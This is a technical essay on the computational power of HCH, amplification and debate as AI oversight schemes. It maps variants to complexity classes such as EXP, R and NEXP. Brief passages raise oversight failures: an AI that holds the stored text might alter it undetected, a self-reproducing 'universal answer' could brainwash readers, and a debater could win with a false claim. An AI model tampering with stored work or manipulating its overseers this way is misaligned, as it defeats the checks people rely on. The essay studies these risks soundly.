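A run of T steps involves about T²/2 different questions, but the tree has more than 2ᵀ copies, because every copy above the bottom level asks at least two questions. If an exponential-time machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, the number of different questions is exponential in n, but the number of copies is doubly exponential, at more than 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

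On this tree, the depth-first walk that gave the PSPACE bound would need exponential rather than polynomial memory, because it would store a path with one copy for each of the T steps. It would also visit every copy in the doubly exponential tree, whereas storing answers avoids those visits.

M doesn't have to use either method. In iterated amplification, the trained system X would serve as the table, answering a sub-question from what it has already learned instead of consulting all the way down to time 0 again. But even if X learned perfectly, each round of training would extend its correct answers by only one time step, so a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still take about 2¹⁰⁰ rounds.

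### Alternating machines and self-reductions

Chandra and colleagues used two arguments to prove that alternating polynomial space equals EXP, and both have counterparts here.

The proof that alternating polynomial space reaches EXP works backwards through a machine's history, one position at a time. To check that a given symbol is in position j at time t, a process guesses the symbols in the neighbouring positions at time t − 1, checks that they would produce it, and sends offspring to verify the guesses. The proof treats the machine's state as an extra symbol on the tape, so each check involves four positions instead of three. The process has to guess the symbols because its offspring can report only acceptance or rejection, which is also why it had to guess midpoints in the PSPACE proof.

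The upper bound comes from an algorithm that lists every configuration that fits in the allowed memory and labels them all as undecided. It then goes over the list repeatedly, updating labels until nothing changes. For a list of N entries, this takes at most N passes, the same as for the table of answers.

Complexity theorists have also studied sets that satisfy a yes-or-no version of the HCH equation. A set is self-reducible if a polynomial-time machine can decide whether a string belongs to it by asking whether certain other strings do. *P-Immune Sets with Holes Lack Self-Reducibility Properties* (Hemaspaandra and Hempel, 2001) cites a 1990 theorem by Balcázar about sets for which those other strings all come earlier when strings are sorted by length and then alphabetically. Every such set is decidable in time 2^(cn) for some constant c. The order guarantees that the recursion ends, and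 it lets a machine fill in the rows of the table in order, starting from the first string. The bound is tighter than EXP because no question can be longer than the one that prompted it, whereas the cap on message length in HCH may be any polynomial.

How far back a question may refer also affects what can be computed. In *The Power of Local Self-Reductions*, Beigel and Straubing number the strings and let the machine for string x ask only about the k strings just before it, where k is fixed. They prove that every set decided this way is in PSPACE, and that k = 3 is enough for some PSPACE-complete sets. The sets are in PSPACE because a machine can count upwards from the first string, remembering only the last k answers.

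The same method would need too much memory for the cell-by-cell strategy. If its questions are numbered row by row, with all the cells at time 0 first, then all the cells at time 1, and so on, a question about time t depends on answers from about a full row earlier, and a row may have exponentially many cells. Even a machine that discarded answers as soon as possible would have to store a whole row, which is the same tape that was too long to send in Hubinger's first proof.

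### Language models that call themselves

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove a result about language models that is similar to the EXP result. Their model can call itself on a sub-task. Each call starts with a fresh context (the text the model can attend to at one time) and returns only its final answer. If each context holds at most S(n) symbols, where S(n) is at least n, the model can solve every problem solvable in time 2^O(S(n)). For polynomial S(n), this covers all of EXP, whereas a model that writes out all its reasoning in one context of that length can solve only problems in P.

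Their proof keeps contexts short in the same way as the reader's comment, giving each one the original input plus a few extra symbols, enough to record a time step and a tape position. They also prove a matching upper bound that holds for any fixed program managing the calls. Such a program may rewrite prompts, use tools or combine several models, but it cannot solve problems that require more than 2^O(S(n)) time, as long as each call stays within S(n) symbols and the tools and models are not too powerful themselves.

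Yang and colleagues note that their simulation may need exponentially deep recursion and that repeated calls may increase the amount of text the model generates. Storing answers would reduce that amount, but their basic model doesn't store them, so it is closer to the tree than to the table.

With a fixed number of levels, HCH stays in P, but their recursive models can solve every problem solvable with S(n) memory, which is PSPACE when S(n) is polynomial. The results differ because depth is counted differently. Their proof uses tail recursion, in which a caller that would only pass on the reply need not wait for it. Every copy in Hubinger's first chain just repeats the answer it receives, so if each copy could leave as soon as it had asked its question, the chain would never have more than a couple of copies waiting, however many steps the machine took. HCH counts every copy in the chain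 as a level.

### Polynomial in the length of what?

All of these bounds assume that the cap depends on the length of the first question, which the definition of HCH doesn't require. Hubinger lets questions and answers be any finite strings, and observes that a polynomial-time H can write only answers of polynomial size. But an algorithm's running time is normally measured against the length of its own input, and the input to a copy deep in the tree is the question it received, which may be longer than the first one.

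Hubinger's proofs use the narrower reading. He measures H's work against the length of the original problem, and in his proof for market making, H returns an empty string when an input is too long for that limit. Every message in his chain includes the original problem, so a copy of H could work out the limit. But the copy would have to follow the limit as an instruction, because the equation M(q) = H(q, M) doesn't enforce it.

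The wider reading makes HCH far more powerful. The argument for this is derived from the definitions and is not a theorem that Hubinger states. It uses his first chain without the assumption about memory. A Turing machine can add at most one cell to the used part of its tape in one step, so each copy receives a configuration and passes on one that is at most slightly longer. Each copy's work is still proportional to the length of its own question. The chain can therefore follow any machine that halts, however long its tape becomes, and the same backward count proves that the answer is right. So HCH accesses R, the class of all problems that some program always decides, without any pointers. It cannot go beyond R with recursions that end, because an ordinary program could run the whole tree.

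Growth of one symbol per level has this effect only because the depth is unlimited. If the length of messages is squared at every level, as in the earlier example, even shallow trees become powerful. By padding their questions with meaningless symbols, the copies can turn a question of 100 symbols into one of 10³² symbols in four consultations. Since 10³² is more than 2¹⁰⁰, the copy that receives this question can run a 2¹⁰⁰-step algorithm by itself in fewer steps than its question has symbols.

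The table compares the two readings. Its right-hand column is part of the same derivation, and the entries there are exact because, for any limited depth, the total work in the tree is at most a fixed power of the length of the longest message that depth allows.

| Greatest depth | Limit set by the first question | Limit set by each copy's own question |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | P | P |
| Logarithmic | Within quasi-polynomial time | EXP |
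| Polynomial | PSPACE | Doubly exponential time |
| Unlimited, but every chain ends | EXP | R |

The wider interpretation defeats the purpose of replacing the person with a polynomial-time algorithm. H was supposed to represent a weak supervisor, and a copy that reads 10³² symbols is not weak in any useful sense, even if its running time is linear in the length of its input. A cap on message size set by the first question keeps every copy's job small but limits the tree to EXP. With pointers, the tree can reach R while each copy still reads only a little.

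## Pointers to stored text

Weak HCH with a message cap cannot solve problems outside EXP, because a copy of H can learn about the rest of the tree only from short messages. In strong HCH the messages are still short, but they can contain pointers to text of any length, which may itself contain more pointers.

### What a message may contain

Ought explains pointers with its multiplication example. A worker who asks "What is 300 × 5019?" can put each number in square brackets, and the next worker then sees a tag in place of each number. That worker can open a tag to read the number, or copy the tag into a sub-question without reading it. Hiding a three-digit number achieves little, but pointers also work for a list of a million items, which no worker could read in 15 minutes, and for a book, where the worker sees the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest.

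A message in strong HCH may also point to a copy of the person, which makes a continuing exchange possible. Ought traces this idea to Christiano's post "Strong HCH". H first creates a copy that has not yet seen any messages, and receives a pointer to it, say @1. When H sends a question to @1, H gets back an answer and a new pointer, @2, to the copy as it is after answering. The copy at @2 remembers the exchange, so H can ask it a follow-up question. The pointer @1 still leads to the copy as it was at the start, so H can try a different opening as often as it likes. H can also pass @2 to another copy, which can then ask its own follow-up questions.

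Nobody can save a person's state of mind and return to it later. Ought suggests approximating this with written records. A different worker would handle each follow-up after reading the notes from the exchange, so anything the first worker remembered but did not write down would be lost.

If H is an algorithm, the record of an exchange can hold everything that matters, so a follow-up to @2 is equivalent to a new question with a pointer to that record. Being able to continue an exchange may make H's instructions simpler, but it doesn't let HCH solve any problems that it couldn't solve with pointers to text. The proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* can therefore use a narrower version of strong HCH, in which messages point only to text and every consultation starts afresh.

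In Alex Zhu's version, from *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, copies read and write a shared memory. This fits the HCH equation, M(q) = H(q, M), less well. The equation gives each question a single answer, but if copies can overwrite the memory, the answer may depend on when a copy asks. Ought avoids the problem by never changing stored text. A copy that wants to alter a list makes a new list, which can share its unaltered parts with the old one. Each copy then only has to return whatever most helps the copy that asked. If copies could overwrite text, they would also have to consider the effects on work elsewhere in the tree.

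When a message contains pointers, the q in the equation must include both the message and all the text reachable through them. M may therefore answer two questions with the same wording differently if their pointers lead to different text.

### One machine step with linked lists

Hubinger's proof for strong HCH uses the same chain as his first proof for weak HCH, with each copy carrying out one machine step. Here, though, H stores the tape as two linked lists instead of passing it inside the message. A linked list is a series of small pieces of text, each holding one item and a pointer to the next piece. One list holds the tape to the left of the head and the other holds the tape to the right. Both start next to the head and run outwards.

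The question that each copy receives contains the original problem, the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and a pointer to each list. If the machine has to move right, the copy proceeds as follows:

1. Look up the machine's rule for this state and symbol. The rule gives the symbol to write and the new state. If the new state is "accept" or "reject", answer and stop.
2. Create a new piece of text that holds the symbol just written and the old left pointer. This piece is now the start of the left list.
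3. Follow the right pointer to the first piece of the right list. The symbol there is the new symbol under the head, and the pointer there is the new right pointer. If the list has ended, the new symbol is a blank.
4. Ask M about the new configuration and repeat its answer.

For a move to the left, the two lists swap roles.

Suppose the tape contains a b c d e, with the head on c and the machine in state 1. The rule for this case is to write x, move right and enter state 2.

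| Part of the question | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| State | 1 | 2 |
| Symbol under the head | c | d |
| Left pointer leads to | b, then a | x, then b, then a |
| Right pointer leads to | d, then e | e |

The copy read only the text holding d and wrote only the text holding x. It never looked at a, b or e, so the step would take the same work if there were a billion more cells to the left of a. As *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out, the step itself takes constant time, so almost all of a copy's time goes into copying the original problem into the next question.

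The proof uses doubly linked lists, in which each piece also points back to the one before it. H doesn't need the backward pointers, because the head only moves to the first piece of one of the lists. They would also create extra work if stored text could never change. To attach x in front of b, H would have to replace b with a piece that points back to x, then replace a with a piece that points back to the new b, and so on to the end of the tape.

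When the tape is accessed through pointers, the proof no longer needs to assume polynomial memory. The chain can follow any machine that halts, and counting backward from the end of the run still works, so strong HCH accesses R.

HCH can reach the same class with growing messages, but pointers keep each copy's work proportional to the length of the original problem. HCH cannot go beyond R in either case as long as every chain of consultations ends. Hubinger's revised list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) keeps strong HCH at R. It also places market making at R with pointers and at EXP without them.

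### What the proof needs from the store

Hubinger doesn't describe where the text is kept, but the proof only works if the store meets some demanding conditions.

The text must stay as the copies wrote it. In the example, the machine might not return to b for another 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If something altered b in the meantime, the copy that read it would apply the machine's rule correctly to the wrong symbol. Nothing in the question would alert that copy, and no other copy would notice, because none of them reads the whole tape. In an actual system, the AI that answers the questions might also hold the stored text, so relying on the text to stay unaltered would be a serious assumption about the AI's behaviour.

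The store must also be unlimited. Every move of the head creates a new piece of text, so a run of 2¹⁰⁰ moves would leave about 10³⁰ pieces if old ones were never deleted. Deleting them reduces the storage needed, but only to the size of the tape. For any memory limit that a program can calculate from n, R contains problems that need more. Real computers have limited memory, so R is a limit for an ideal version of HCH that no physical system could match.

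Finally, H must be able to pass on a pointer however long its address is. If the store holds N pieces of text, some addresses need about log₂ N binary digits. That is only 100 digits for 2¹⁰⁰ pieces. But a machine that halts may use 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ cells, and some addresses would then need about 10³⁰ digits, too many for H to copy. The proof therefore has to count passing on a pointer of any length as a single step.

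The tags in Ought's examples suggest how this could work. H sees "#1" and "#2", and the system keeps track of what they refer to. H never handles an address, but the system still has to, and the limit on H's time doesn't cover the system's work.

### Capping the stored text

Suppose that the total length of the text reachable from any message by following pointers is at most exponential in n, the length of the first question, counting each stored piece once. Every copy still works for only polynomial time, and every chain of consultations still ends. Hubinger's posts contain no result for this case, so the bounds here are derived by combining his proofs with the table of answers used for weak HCH.

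The cap solves the problem with addresses. If the system restarts its numbering of the pieces for each message, exponentially many pieces need addresses of only polynomial length, which H can read and write in full.

For the lower bound, take any machine that uses exponential memory. Such machines solve the problems in the class EXPSPACE. The linked-list proof works for them unchanged, because the tape always fits under the cap. Old pieces of text don't accumulate, since the cap covers only text that a message leads to. In the example, nothing in the new question leads to the piece that held d. So HCH with this cap accesses EXPSPACE, although the chain may now have doubly exponentially many links.

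For the upper bound, a single machine can again fill in a table of answers, but each row must now represent a message together with all the text it leads to. If that text has at most L symbols, the number of possible rows is exponential in L. Since L is exponential in n, the table has doubly exponentially many rows. The machine makes at most as many passes over the table as there are rows, so the total work is roughly the square of the number of rows, multiplied by the much smaller time needed to run H and look up replies. This is still doubly exponential, so every problem that HCH can solve under this cap is solvable in doubly exponential time.

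The power of capped strong HCH therefore lies between EXPSPACE and doubly exponential time. A better strategy for H reaches the upper bound, so it doesn't matter here that nobody has proved the two classes differ.

The strategy is the one that raised weak HCH from PSPACE to EXP, in which H asks what is in cell x at time t. For a machine that runs for doubly exponential time, x and t may have exponentially many digits, so no copy can read them. H can store each number as a linked list of binary digits, starting with the last digit, and let the copies share the arithmetic. To subtract 1 from t, a copy looks at the last digit:

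- If it is 1, the copy changes it to 0 and keeps the rest of the list.
- If it is 0, the copy changes it to 1 and asks another copy to subtract 1 from the rest.

For example, three copies can subtract 1 from binary 100 by changing one digit each, which gives 011. Adding 1 works similarly, and a chain of copies can check whether t is 0 by looking at one digit each. When t is 0, the copy must also find out whether cell x belongs to the original input. It can read the last few digits of x itself and ask whether all the others are 0. The top copy needs a time limit T with exponentially many digits, which a chain of copies can write one digit at a time.

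Each copy does little work, and every number fits under the cap. The chains end because each arithmetic question leads to a shorter list, and each question about a cell leads to questions about an earlier time. Any solution to the HCH equation therefore answers these questions correctly. So with an exponential cap on reachable text, strong HCH solves exactly the problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

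| Text that a message may lead to | Problems HCH can solve if every chain ends |
|---|---|
| Polynomial in n | EXP |
| Exponential in n | Doubly exponential time |
| Unlimited | R |

The first row is the same as for weak HCH, because a copy could paste a polynomial amount of text into its message. The time hierarchy theorem implies that doubly exponential time is larger than EXP, and a similar argument proves that R is larger still. Each increase in the table is therefore a gain in power that doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about complexity classes.

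### Working on text that nobody has read whole

Pointers are useful to a person even where they add nothing to the complexity class. A worker with 15 minutes can't read a list of a million numbers, though a polynomial-time algorithm can. Given a pointer to the list, the worker can find the smallest number by looking at the first entry, asking another worker for the smallest of the rest, and comparing the two. This takes a chain of about a million workers. As with averaging, repeated halving reduces the depth to about 20 levels, provided the system stores the list as a tree that splits in half at each level.

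Copies that read so little also face fewer different situations. In the linked-list proof, H's action depends only on the machine's state, the symbol under the head and the one neighbouring symbol H looks up. For a machine with ten states and four symbols, there are at most 160 combinations, however long the tape is. Ought points out that if a worker chose an action without reading the text behind a pointer, the system can save work by reusing that action for any text the pointer might lead to.

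Christiano's meta-execution proposal takes this further by hiding the worker's question behind pointers. Normally, a worker reads a question and decides what to do next. In meta-execution, as Ought describes it, the system asks a tree of workers what a worker should do on receiving question #1. A worker who opens #1 sees only a question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3. Opening #2 reveals a word that starts with letter #4, and opening #4 reveals the letter "R". People still make all the decisions, but each works with a fragment of the original question.

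The extra layer takes much more work, since every action in the original tree now needs its own tree. It doesn't enlarge the class of problems HCH can solve, because strong HCH already reaches R. The layer is meant partly to protect workers, since examining a text in pieces may prevent a malfunction that reading it whole would cause.

Stored text may also help with tasks that require a lot of knowledge. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu asks how copies of a person who doesn't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. He thinks this would be hard for weak HCH, where copies have to pass on what they learn in messages. In strong HCH, he thinks the knowledge could build up in the shared memory while the copies work on it like ants in a colony. He is still somewhat confused about the details, and the theorem about R doesn't supply them, since its copies only follow the rules of a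 machine that someone else designed.

A large piece of work can also go wrong even if each worker's part looks sensible. Ought worries that such failures might go unnoticed because nobody sees the whole. It suggests storing the record of the tree as text that workers could examine through pointers. But they would still see only a small part of it at a time, and Ought expects examining it this way to be hard for the same reasons that solving any complex problem in small pieces is hard. A system that could reason well about its own large computations could use that ability to fix how it splits up problems, but it may have to fix this before it can reason that well.

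## Questions whose chain of consultation never ends

Both results for unlimited depth (EXP with a message cap and R with pointers) assumed that every chain of consultations ends. The equation M(q) = H(q, M) doesn't require this. A copy of H may ask M the same question it has just received, or start a chain that goes on forever. HCH's answer then depends on which of three definitions of HCH we use.

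### Three readings of HCH

On the first reading, HCH is the limit of ever deeper finite trees. Let M₀ give an empty reply to every question, and let M₁(q) = H(q, M₀), M₂(q) = H(q, M₁), and so on. If the sequence M₀(q), M₁(q), M₂(q), … settles on an answer, that is HCH's answer to q.

The second reading counts an answer only if finished consultations determine it. The table of answers from the upper bound for EXP collects exactly these answers, but some of its rows may now stay blank forever.

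On the third reading, any M that satisfies the equation for every question counts as HCH, regardless of how M produces its answers. Hubinger's definition of accessing a class uses this reading and requires every such M to answer correctly.

When every chain ends, the three readings agree, because the answers at the ends of the chains determine all the others. The readings differ in two small examples. In the first, a copy asks M its own question and repeats the reply. In the second, a copy asks M its own question and returns the opposite of the reply, or yes if the reply is empty.

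| Reading | The copy relays its question | The copy returns the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Ever deeper trees | The empty reply from the bottom, at every depth | Yes, no, yes, no, without settling |
| Forced answers | Blank | Blank |
| Any self-consistent M | Every answer is allowed | No M satisfies the equation |

Programming languages with recursive rules have the same problem. *Negation in Datalog*, a textbook chapter on a language for querying databases, gives an example that translates into two questions, A and B. A copy that receives A asks both A and B, and answers no only if both replies are yes. A copy that receives B asks A and returns the opposite. If A were no, B would be yes, and then A would have to be yes. So the only M that satisfies the equation answers yes to A and no to B. But if the bottom copies treat an empty reply as a no, trees of increasing depth alternate between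 yes to both questions and no to both, and never reach that solution.

It often doesn't determine the answers. If A and B each return the opposite of the other's answer, M may answer yes to A and no to B, or the reverse. The chapter points out that nothing in the program could favour one solution in symmetric cases like this. It also describes a way of interpreting programs that leaves such facts "unknown", much as the second reading leaves rows blank.

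### The objection about many fixed points

When cousin_it objected that HCH probably has many fixed points, one of the examples was a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. An M that gave this answer to every question would satisfy the equation. Christiano agreed that if the questions aren't well-founded, meaning that some chain never ends, specifying H doesn't specify HCH, and there is a whole class of solutions. If one of them is bad, he replied, somebody has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

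When every chain of consultation ends, the universal answer can't persist merely by reproducing itself, because the copies at the bottom never read it and so never pass it up. The person is still not immune to persuasion, because a sound chain of copies might still produce something harmful.

In the same comments, Vaniver noted that a person who passes every question on unchanged builds "an infinite tower that never does any work". Vaniver suggested sending along the list of questions asked so far, so that a copy can notice when A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. If message length is capped, the list would soon become too long to send, but a counter would take much less space. If each question carries a number that falls by one with every consultation, and a copy that sees zero must answer alone, every chain ends. The number can start exponentially high with only polynomially many digits,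 so HCH can still solve every problem in EXP.

### Why strong HCH gets R and not RE

The linked-list proof shows that strong HCH solves any problem in R. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger limits the claim to machines "known to halt", but a program for a problem in RE may run forever when the answer is no.

Suppose H simulates such a program, one step per copy, and the program never halts. Write c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on for its successive configurations. Each copy repeats the reply of the next, so the equation demands only that

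M(c₀) = M(c₁) = M(c₂) = …

An M that answers no at every step satisfies this condition, but so does an M that answers yes at every step, and the second M is wrong. The proof's induction counted backwards from the halting step, so it doesn't work here because the chain has no halting step.

Forced answers don't take HCH beyond R either, because an ordinary program can find each of them by running the consultations. If a program never halts, its row stays blank, and no one can tell at any finite stage whether a blank row will be filled later or stay blank forever.

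The limit of finite trees behaves differently. Suppose H answers no whenever M's reply is empty. If the program halts, trees too shallow to reach the halting step return no, and deep enough trees return yes. If it never halts, every tree returns no. The sequence settles on the right answer in both cases, so this reading solves the halting problem. The solution is strange because you can't tell from any one tree's no whether a deeper tree would return yes.

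### Depth as a clock

The readings also seem to give different classes when the message cap applies. I derived both the argument in this part and the certificate argument that follows from the definitions; neither is a published theorem about HCH. Both arguments assume that every message includes the original problem x, as in Hubinger's proofs. This lets copies know the cap and makes M's answers about x a finite table.

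Under the cap, forced answers give EXP, as before. The limit of finite trees gives EXPSPACE, the problems solvable with exponential memory. To get there, H asks what is in cell c of a machine's tape but leaves out the time:

1. Ask M about cells c − 1, c and c + 1.
2. If the replies are empty, answer with what cell c holds at the start of the run.
3. Otherwise, apply the machine's rule and answer with what cell c holds one step later.

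M₁ then describes the tape at the start, M₂ describes it after one step, and so on. The depth of the tree tracks the time, so no message has to include it, and the machine can run for doubly exponential time. Once the machine halts, the answers stop changing. The top copy asks about cell 0, where the machine writes its result.

HCH can't do better than this under the first reading. A machine with exponential memory can store the whole table for Mₖ, compute the table for Mₖ₊₁ from it, and erase the old one. There are at most doubly exponentially many possible tables, so after that many rounds the sequence must be repeating, and the answer to x has settled if it ever will.

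### Guessing a certificate

On the third reading, suppose M is deterministic. Call H's strategy successful if every self-consistent M is right and at least one such M exists. Hubinger's definition includes only the first condition. If "optimal" means self-consistent, H could meet that condition for any problem by including one contradictory question, because no M would then be self-consistent and the condition would hold vacuously.

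Under this reading, HCH solves exactly the problems that are in both NEXP and coNEXP. For these problems, both yes and no answers have certificates that an algorithm can check in exponential time. For example, a small circuit might specify the 2ⁿ digits of a number, and the question is whether the number's largest prime factor ends in 7. The list of prime factors is a certificate for either answer. It can be checked in exponential time, but no known algorithm can find it that quickly.

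Let C be the algorithm that checks a claimed answer and its certificate. H deals with five kinds of question about x:

1. **The claim.** H asks M this same question, answers yes if M says yes, and otherwise answers no. M may hold either answer.
2. **Bit i of the certificate.** H relays this question in the same way, answering 1 or 0. The certificate may have exponentially many bits, but i has only polynomially many digits.
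3. **Cell c at time t in C's run.** H uses the cell-by-cell method from the EXP proof. At time 0, a copy that needs the claim or a bit of the certificate asks M for it.
4. **The audit.** H asks how C's run ended. If C accepted, H answers yes. If C rejected, H asks M the audit question again and returns the opposite.
5. **The problem x itself.** H asks for the claim and repeats it.

H answers no to anything else without consulting M.

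M can hold any claim and any certificate, since it only relays them. Together they fix all the answers about C's run, because each of those questions leads to an earlier time. If C rejects, the audit question has no consistent answer, so M is not self-consistent. Only the true answer has a certificate that C accepts, so every self-consistent M must hold the true answer. Such an M exists because the true answer always has such a certificate.

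No copy working on x ever asks the audit question. It works only because the equation must hold for every question, including those that no copy in the tree asks.

The audit also shows why a certificate for yes isn't enough. If H let M answer no without evidence, M could answer no every time. If H accepted only a certificate for yes, no self-consistent M would exist when the true answer was no.

For the upper bound, the table of M's answers about x can serve as a certificate. It has exponentially many rows, and an algorithm can check it in exponential time by running H on each row. If H's strategy is successful, a self-consistent table that answers yes to x exists exactly when yes is correct, and the same holds for no. So the problem is in both NEXP and coNEXP, which exactly matches the lower bound.

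| Reading, with a message cap | Problems HCH can solve |
|---|---|
| Forced answers | EXP |
| Any self-consistent M, if M is deterministic | NEXP ∩ coNEXP |
| Ever deeper trees | EXPSPACE |

Each class in the table contains the one above it, though nobody has proved that any two of them differ.

Without the cap, the same device extends strong HCH beyond R. Suppose M claims, through a relayed question, either that a program halts after a certain number of steps or that it never halts. H audits the first kind of claim by running the program for that many steps. H audits the second kind with a separate question for every number N, which becomes contradictory if the program halts within N steps. Each audit ends, and a false claim fails at least one of them. Every self-consistent M is therefore right about halting, so the third reading gives HCH all of RE. Hubinger's R is still a correct lower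 bound, but it is the exact answer only if the chains have to end.

### If M may answer at random

The certificate trick depends on M being deterministic. Suppose instead that M assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each question, and each consultation samples a new answer. M is then self-consistent if its probabilities match H's. If M answers yes to the contradictory question with probability p, H answers yes with probability 1 − p, and these match when p = 1/2. A failed audit therefore no longer rules anything out, so M can be self-consistent while making a false claim with an invalid certificate.

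Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use randomness to avoid the same paradox. Their oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, roughly of the form "Is the probability that this program returns 1 greater than p?" When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks this question about itself, with p set to one half, and does the opposite of what the oracle answers. It then returns 1 half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle of this kind always exists.

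A random M always exists under the message cap too. There are finitely many questions and answers, and H's probabilities vary continuously with M's, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one M whose probabilities match H's. There may be more than one, and if H simply relays a question to M, any answer probabilities still match. The EXP result still holds, because H answers the questions at the ends of chains alone, which leaves M nothing to randomise.

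The choice of loss may make the trick work again, however. Suppose the loss is the usual logarithmic penalty, which is zero only if M assigned probability one to the answer H gave. An M that assigns probability one half on the audit question then has a positive loss, which a deterministic, self-consistent M avoids. If optimal means having the lowest possible loss, and not just matching probabilities, M must again hold a valid certificate.

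Physicists' models of time travel raise a similar choice. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) studies computers that can send data into their own past. If a computer receives a bit from the future and sends back its opposite, neither 0 nor 1 is consistent, but under a rule that David Deutsch proposed in 1991, the bit may be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The computer can also find a certificate that passes a given check, though nobody computed it. It receives a string from the future, sends it back unchanged if it passes the check, and otherwise sends back the next string in order. If any string passes, a valid one arrives in every consistent history.

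This method avoids contradictory questions, so it would also work for a random M if the certificate fit in a single reply. But HCH can already find a certificate that short by searching. An exponentially long certificate has to be spread over many questions, and a random M may give a different bit each time a copy asks, so the copies may not all be checking the same certificate.

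## How HCH compares with debate

In HCH, each copy of H asks the questions its instructions call for, and M's answers only have to be consistent with one another. Nobody has the job of looking for mistakes. Debate gives that job to an opponent. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge H reads everything and picks a winner. For yes-or-no questions, Alice is the debater who defends yes and Bob is the one who defends no.

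Debate is a game in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts her answer, and Bob's is one minus that probability. If the judge is deterministic and both debaters see every statement, one of them can always force a win. Debate solves a problem under optimal play if the debater with the right answer can always force a win.

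### What each round adds

If the debate consists of a single statement x from Alice, she wins when H(q, x) accepts. Her statement works as a certificate, so the game solves the problems in NP. If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice needs an x that survives every reply:

there exists an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

Problems of this form, including the circuit problem from the table of classes, make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the circuit problem, Alice shows a small circuit and claims that it computes the same function as the original. Bob names an input where he claims the two circuits differ, and the judge runs both on it. If the circuits agree on every input, Bob cannot win.

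Each further statement adds a quantifier, so a debate with a fixed number k of statements solves the problems on the kth level of the hierarchy. The proof that Irving and colleagues give for PSPACE, which takes polynomially many statements, is very short. By a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem can take the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

for some polynomial-time H, and the designer makes that H the judge.

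### One path through the tree

The three-variable formula that HCH solved earlier was

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y differs from z).

As a debate, it becomes a game in which Alice claims that the formula is true. She chooses the "there exists" variables and Bob chooses the "for all" variable, in the order in which they appear:

1. Alice sets x to true.
2. Bob sets y to true.
3. Alice sets z to false.

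The judge substitutes the three values, finds that both conditions hold, and declares Alice the winner. If Bob had set y to false, Alice would have set z to true and still won. But if she had set x to false, Bob would have set y to false, and she would have lost with either value of z.

HCH needed 15 copies of H for this formula, and the debate needed three moves and one check. With 100 variables, HCH needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰ copies, while the debate needs 100 moves. HCH tries both values of every variable because H doesn't know which one matters. Debate leaves that choice to Alice and Bob, who must somehow know what the rest of the tree looks like.

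So the judge can learn about the whole tree from the path only if both debaters choose well. Suppose they debate only the part of the formula that remains when x is false. That part is false, and Bob can prove it by setting y to false. If he sets y to true by mistake, Alice sets z to false and wins with a false claim, even though the judge has made no error and nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

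Counting the primes below 2ⁿ also takes HCH a whole tree, which visits every number in the range, while debate follows a single path down that tree. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After n rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

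Irving and colleagues also give an everyday example about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters don't list everything relevant, such as the beaches or the weather in February. If Alice answered Bali with "Hawaii" instead of an objection, she should lose, because Bali would already have been enough to refute Alaska. This rule keeps the debate on one path, though it seems harsh compared with ordinary conversation.

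### Why k rounds are stronger than k levels

HCH with a fixed number of levels solves only the problems in P. Debate with a fixed number of rounds solves the problems in a level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is larger than P unless P equals NP. The limit on levels restricts how deeply HCH can nest subquestions, while the limit on rounds restricts how many times the debaters can take turns.

A copy of H can ask at most p(n) questions, so each added level multiplies the number of possibilities the tree can examine by at most a polynomial factor. A debater who makes an m-bit statement chooses from 2ᵐ possibilities, and Alice may have searched all of them before she speaks. In the earlier NP example, a formula with 200 variables, one statement from Alice is enough, while the binary HCH tree needed 200 levels.

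The holiday question has this structure if the judge can compare any two plans. Suppose the holiday lasts 50 days, with ten possible activities for each day, which makes 10⁵⁰ plans. In debate, two statements are enough to settle which plan is best. Bob wins if he can improve on Alice's opening plan, so she has to open with the best one. In HCH, a copy that can ask 1,000 questions can try every combination of activities for three days, so the tree needs 17 levels. Irving and colleagues make the same comparison and conclude that shallow debate is more powerful than shallow amplification. They add that this advantage disappears if amplification also trains a system to pick the sub-questions adversarially. A powerful AI system would then choose which branch to examine, as in debate, and H would no longer have to cover them all.

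The gap also closes at polynomial depth. An HCH tree with polynomially many levels can try all the values of a polynomially long statement, one bit at a time, so it can imitate any debate of polynomial length. It replaces each statement of m bits with m levels of questions and combines the answers with OR for Alice's statements and AND for Bob's.

### Hubinger's list

Hubinger's updated list from July 2020 seems to tell a different story. It ranks proposals by the largest class that each one provably accesses.

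| Class | Proposals |
|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modeling, market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers |

In market making, the second model is rewarded for showing H arguments that shift the first model's prediction. In recursive reward modeling, a model learns to predict how H would rate an agent's behaviour, and a new agent is trained to score well on those predictions. Previously trained agents help H give the ratings. In approval-based amplification, H scores M's answers, whereas in the ordinary version M imitates H's answers.

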